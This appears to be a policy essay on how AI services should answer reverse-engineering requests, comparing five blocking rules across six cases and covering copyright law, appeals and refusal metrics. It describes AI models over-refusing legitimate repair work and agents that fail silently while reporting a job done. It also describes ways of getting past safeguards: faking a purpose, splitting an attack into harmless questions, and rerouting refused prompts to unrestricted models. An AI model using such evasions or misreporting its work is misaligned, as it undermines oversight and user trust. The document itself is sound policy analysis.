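- A hobbyist wants to port a 1990s puzzle game to a current Mac. The publisher has closed, and the disc has no digital lock.
- A workshop wants to know why a train will not start after servicing. The railway that owns the train hired the workshop.
- A developer wants to write a Linux driver for a network card and has decompiled the Windows driver.
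- An independent technician wants to get past the service password on a hospital's scanner to read its error log. The hospital asked for the repair.
- Someone has compared the old and new firmware of a firewall and wants a program that takes over firewalls without the update.
- Someone wants to remove the license check from a design program that is still on sale, then sell copies.

Under a good policy, the AI should help the hobbyist, the workshop, the developer and the technician, and refuse to write the firewall attack. Removing the license check is a copyright problem, like the pirated games discussed earlier, so a company that prohibits it should do so on copyright grounds.

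The table uses a simple version of each rule. The vocabulary rule blocks the words "exploit", "payload", "shell", "bypass" and "crack". The step rule permits explaining and editing code, but not searching binaries for flaws, getting past passwords or writing exploits. The identity rule reserves all help with binaries for verified security workers, which is stricter than any of the companies' defaults. The results are inferences from the rules, since nobody has run this test on a live service.

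| Request | Vocabulary | Technical step | Verified identity | Stated purpose | Target and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port an abandoned game | Answers: a puzzle game is unlikely to contain the words | Answers: it permits decompiling and rewriting | Blocks: the hobbyist does no security work | Answers: the hobbyist wants to play a game they own | Answers: the port affects only the hobbyist's computer |
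| Find why a serviced train will not start | Answers until someone types "bypass" | Explains the code, but may treat the hunt for a lock as a search for flaws | Blocks: a train workshop is not a security team | Answers: the owner wants a repair | Answers, after checking that the change leaves safety checks alone |
| Write a driver | Blocks by accident: network code calls the data in a packet its "payload" | Answers: it permits explaining code | Blocks, unless the developer also does security work | Answers: the developer wants two products to work together | Answers: a driver attacks nothing |
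| Open a repair lock on a scanner | Blocks "bypass" | Blocks: getting past a password is a listed step | Blocks the outside technician | Answers: the hospital wants its own scanner repaired | Answers if the method requires the scanner itself, blocks if it works over a network |
| Turn a patch into an attack | Answers if the attacker avoids the words | Blocks: writing exploits is a listed step | Blocks strangers, answers anyone it has approved | Blocks an honest attacker, answers a lying one | Explains the flaw, blocks the attack |
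| Strip copy protection for resale | Blocks "crack", but answers "make this function return true" | Answers: it permits editing code | Blocks strangers, answers anyone it has approved | Blocks an honest seller, answers a lying one | Answers: nobody else's system is at risk |

The vocabulary rule does worst, because it blocks the driver and can still help with the firewall attack. The simple identity rule fails all four people who deserve help. The step rule fails mainly on the scanner, and it could fail the workshop when the mechanics most need an answer. The purpose rule would get all six cases right if everyone told the truth.

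The scanner is also the hardest case for the target-and-output rule. Suppose the easiest way in is a password that the manufacturer built into every scanner of that model. The same password would open scanners in other hospitals to anyone who could reach them over a network. An AI service could suggest another route, such as a service port on the machine. If there is no other route, the AI service has to choose between delaying the repair and revealing a password that might spread, and it could reasonably ask for evidence of the repair contract first.

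None of the rules handles the design program well, and a company that wants to refuse that request needs a separate copyright rule. The edit alone doesn't show whether to refuse, because the same change to a license check could restore a game whose publisher has switched off its server. But a model with web access can check whether a program is still on sale, which is harder for a seller to fake than a purpose.

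### Faked purposes

The obvious objection to the purpose rule is that people lie about their purpose. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and erase the logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, so careful attackers will use whichever introduction works.

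A supporter of the purpose rule could reply that the law also relies on people's statements and punishes false ones. An AI company can't prosecute anyone, but it can keep a user's statement and compare it with their later requests. If a technician says they are repairing one scanner and then asks how to find others on the internet, the service has good grounds to stop helping. This check deters people who value their accounts but does little about someone using a resold one.

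The bigger problem is that the purpose rule seldom changes the right answer. The service has no need to ask why a user wants a harmless explanation of a puzzle game, and a stated purpose isn't enough to justify providing a program that takes over firewalls. Asking for a purpose and recording it is useful only for the few requests in between, such as the one for the scanner password.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

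The target-and-output rule is more vulnerable to an attacker who splits the work into separate questions. The person with the firewall firmware could ask which function the update changed, what kind of network message reaches it, and what happens when that message is too long. An administrator deciding how urgently to install the update might ask the same questions, so the rule allows all of them. It blocks only the request for the finished program. By then, the attacker has a good description of the flaw and may be able to write the program alone or with another model.

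Linder and colleagues concede this weakness in their framework. They cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where many minor-looking requests added up to a serious attack. They conclude that a service must rate individual requests and track how they combine.

Tracking brings back the problem that honest professionals can have suspicious-looking histories. A company could reduce it by measuring progress toward an attack instead of the amount of low-level work. For example, two hundred questions about a network card that lead to a driver are no cause for concern, but there is reason to intervene when a user asks five questions about a firewall and then asks how to find other firewalls running the old version.

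It also helps to distinguish explaining from acting. Linder and colleagues suggest that an organization might let a model give guidance on actions but not carry them out. An agent could explain the firewall's flaw, for example, but refuse to connect to any firewall that the user hasn't shown to be theirs. Splitting the work is harder here because the service can check the connection's target.

### Hobbyists and identity checks

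Identity checks exclude people with no professional status to show, and Anthropic's list of eligible users has no category for repairers or people who preserve games.

Companies could add those categories. A technician could submit a business registration and a letter from the hospital, which are no harder to check than the evidence Anthropic already accepts from small security testing firms. This would solve the scanner case, but it would do little for the hobbyist, who has no clients and shouldn't have to prove their identity to port a puzzle game.

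Verification makes more sense for someone who needs a working attack because they have a contract to test a client's firewalls. Linder and colleagues propose combining their ratings with levels of verification, so that a service could answer low-risk requests from anyone and reserve the most dangerous output for people it has checked. Users could then work on binaries without being verified, and verification would let them do more.

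### Open-weight models

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argues that the leading AI companies' safeguards now burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse or remove the safety training from one that does. The group calls the time defenders lose a "safety penalty".

This is a strong argument against blocking the game, the driver or the train, since open models can already help with much of that work. It is a weaker argument against blocking the firewall attack. Talos says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but they did far worse on SRE-Bench's binaries. Refusing the hardest work therefore still slows some attackers down.

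Talos advises organizations to set up a gateway that detects refusals and sends the same prompt to an unrestricted model they control. It admits that this means maintaining two systems and that hosting a model requires scarce hardware and staff. A large hospital group could do this, but the independent technician probably could not. If many organizations did, AI companies would see less of the work they most want to monitor, an effect of overblocking that doesn't appear in counts of refused requests.

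### The US ban on supplying circumvention tools

A company that helps the scanner technician get past a password faces a legal question as well as a security one, because the law bans supplying circumvention tools and services. As with the television unlocker, the answer depends on the product's main purpose, its other commercial uses and its marketing. Under the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, marketing by anyone working with the supplier also counts if the supplier knows about it.

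Section 1201(b) applies the same tests to tools for defeating locks that prevent copying rather than access. Copy protection on the design program could fall under either provision, depending on how it works.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) states in its notice of that year's exemptions that the rulemaking held every three years can't lift this ban. Under the statute, an exemption is a defense only to the charge of breaking the lock, so a company that sells scanner-unlocking software breaks the law even if every customer is exempt.

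The permanent exemptions for interoperability, encryption research and security testing allow some tools, but none covers repair or preservation. In its 2017 *Section 1201 Study*, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Congress to let the Librarian authorize third parties to help exempt users, but the statute still doesn't give the Librarian that power.

### Could an AI company be liable for helping an exempt user?

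No US court appears to have decided this. The answer may depend on whether a judge looks at the model or at what it produced. The model should fall outside the ban because it is a general-purpose product. But a copyright owner could argue that a script the model wrote to open the scanner is a tool designed for circumvention, and that the AI company provided it. The company would reply that the user specified the script and that its service only followed instructions.

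A plain-English explanation is easier to defend than a finished script, because Section 1201's ban targets tools and services. Nothing in the section diminishes free speech rights in activities that use computing products, but nobody knows how far that would protect text written by a model.

Marketing is the part a company controls most directly. A company could weaken its own position by advertising that its model opens locks for people with exemptions. Publishing a policy that lists the requests it does not block is different from advertising, but the company's lawyers would want to choose the wording carefully.

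Existing lawsuits against AI companies don't answer the question. Plaintiffs in AI cases have turned to Section 1201 as a new way to challenge scraping, as Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues explain in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims* (2026). Those cases are about how the companies themselves obtained other people's material, not about a user who wants to open a lock, as in the technician's case.

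Ordinary copyright liability is a smaller worry. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox in a suit over its customers' infringement. According to internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*, the Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. That would help an AI company if a user secretly removed the design program's license check to sell copies. A copyright owner would have an even weaker case over the scanner technician, because a repair that is fair use is not infringement. But Cox does not settle claims under the tool ban, which has its own tests.

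A lock must also be effective for Section 1201 to protect it. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* describes how the Lexmark ruling and a later one involving Blizzard compared a weak measure to locking a building's front door while leaving the back door open. If anyone can read the scanner's error log through an unprotected port, the password may not count as an access control for that log. An AI service that suggested using the port would reduce its legal risk and avoid giving out a password that works in other hospitals.

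A supplier that asks a court to confirm in advance that its product is lawful may not get an answer. Yout, a Connecticut company, sued the record industry's trade association for a ruling that its software did not violate Section 1201, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the claim (*Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*, 2022).

Lawsuits under Section 1201 are uncommon. Weinberg's *Unbalanced Interests* (2026) found only 12 with a meaningful connection to the ban on breaking digital locks in the three years to October 2024, and one maker of design software filed five of them. The count leaves out lawsuits over the ban on tools for breaking locks, so it is only a rough guide to an AI company's risk. A company that still chooses to refuse the technician should tell them that the reason is copyright, so that they don't waste time applying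 to a cybersecurity program that can't help.

### Reasons and appeals

Even the best of the five rules will sometimes block the wrong person, so a policy also needs a way to correct mistakes. The provider should first tell the blocked user which rule was applied and whether a typed message, a file or a tool's output triggered it. OpenAI's notice to Klabnik mentioned cybersecurity but did not identify which part of his compiler project had caused the problem. With that information, he could have left one test file out of the session and carried on.

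Companies may worry that explaining a block teaches attackers how to get through, and under a vocabulary rule it would, because a user who learns that "payload" caused the block will choose another word. If a company can't safely explain a rule, the rule is probably based on the wrong criteria. The target-and-output rule is safer to explain. Telling someone that the service won't write a working attack on firewalls they don't own gives them nothing to exploit, since they want the attack itself.

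Appeals are harder to provide, because a large service may wrongly flag thousands of requests a day, more than people can review. An automated second check could handle single blocks, while human reviewers focus on account bans and on projects that hit the same block repeatedly. If reviewers grant an appeal, the decision should cover the rest of the project, or the user will be blocked again at the next message.

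Anthropic's current rules offer less than this. Its guide to the Cyber Verification Program describes no way to appeal an individual block, and the company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A useful appeal process would also need a deadline measured in hours for urgent repairs like the one on the Polish train.

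### Published error rates

Campbell and colleagues propose that developers measure how often models refuse legitimate requests, how those refusals affect the user's work, and whether the models respond sensibly to context. For reverse engineering, developers would need separate figures for repair, drivers, preservation and malware analysis. A single cybersecurity average could be low despite a high error rate on firmware, because it could include thousands of easy questions about passwords.

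A refusal's effect on the work matters most for agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused question, while an agent may fail silently and report the job as done. A company that counted only blocked messages would record one error even if the block made an agent abandon an afternoon's analysis.

Companies would be tempted to test themselves on easy requests, so outsiders should choose the test set. They could start with many versions of the six requests here, as long as they included the firewall attack. Without it, a service that answered everything would get a perfect score. Customers can also collect figures. Talos advises security teams to audit how often their requests are refused, and a hospital group could do the same for repair requests and publish the result.

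### Scheduled review

A rule that made sense for one model may be wrong for the next. The US exemption process shows the value of fixed dates, public evidence and written reasons, but taking part is a lot of work. Weinberg counts 96 organizations and individuals who together submitted more than 1,000 pages in the 2024 cycle. Most of the work fell to unpaid academics, nonprofits and law school clinics.

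People without that support can lose out. One exemption let players with physical disabilities use alternative controls for video games. The Copyright Office did not consider renewing it in the 2024 cycle because nobody had petitioned, and NTIA warned against assuming that nobody needed it. NTIA also quotes Ken Austin, a petitioner who was "not an attorney or CEO" and who asked at a hearing whom he could contact to come better prepared in three years.

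An AI company could avoid this by doing the work itself, since it has the logs and its users do not. It could also reverse the default in Section 1201, under which permissions end unless someone renews them, by letting restrictions end unless the company showed that they still stopped something dangerous. The classifier that Anthropic tightened after Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would have had trouble passing such a review, because the much smaller Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

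Three years would also be far too long between reviews, because GPT-6 Astra was much better at reading binaries than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released earlier the same year. Reviewing the policy every six months, and whenever a major model is released, would be more realistic.

Some reviews should lead to stricter rules. The target-and-output rule lets a service explain what a firewall update fixed, on the assumption that turning the explanation into an attack still takes skill. If testers found that a cheap open-weight model could reliably do this, the company would have to reconsider how much detail it gives before most customers have installed the update.
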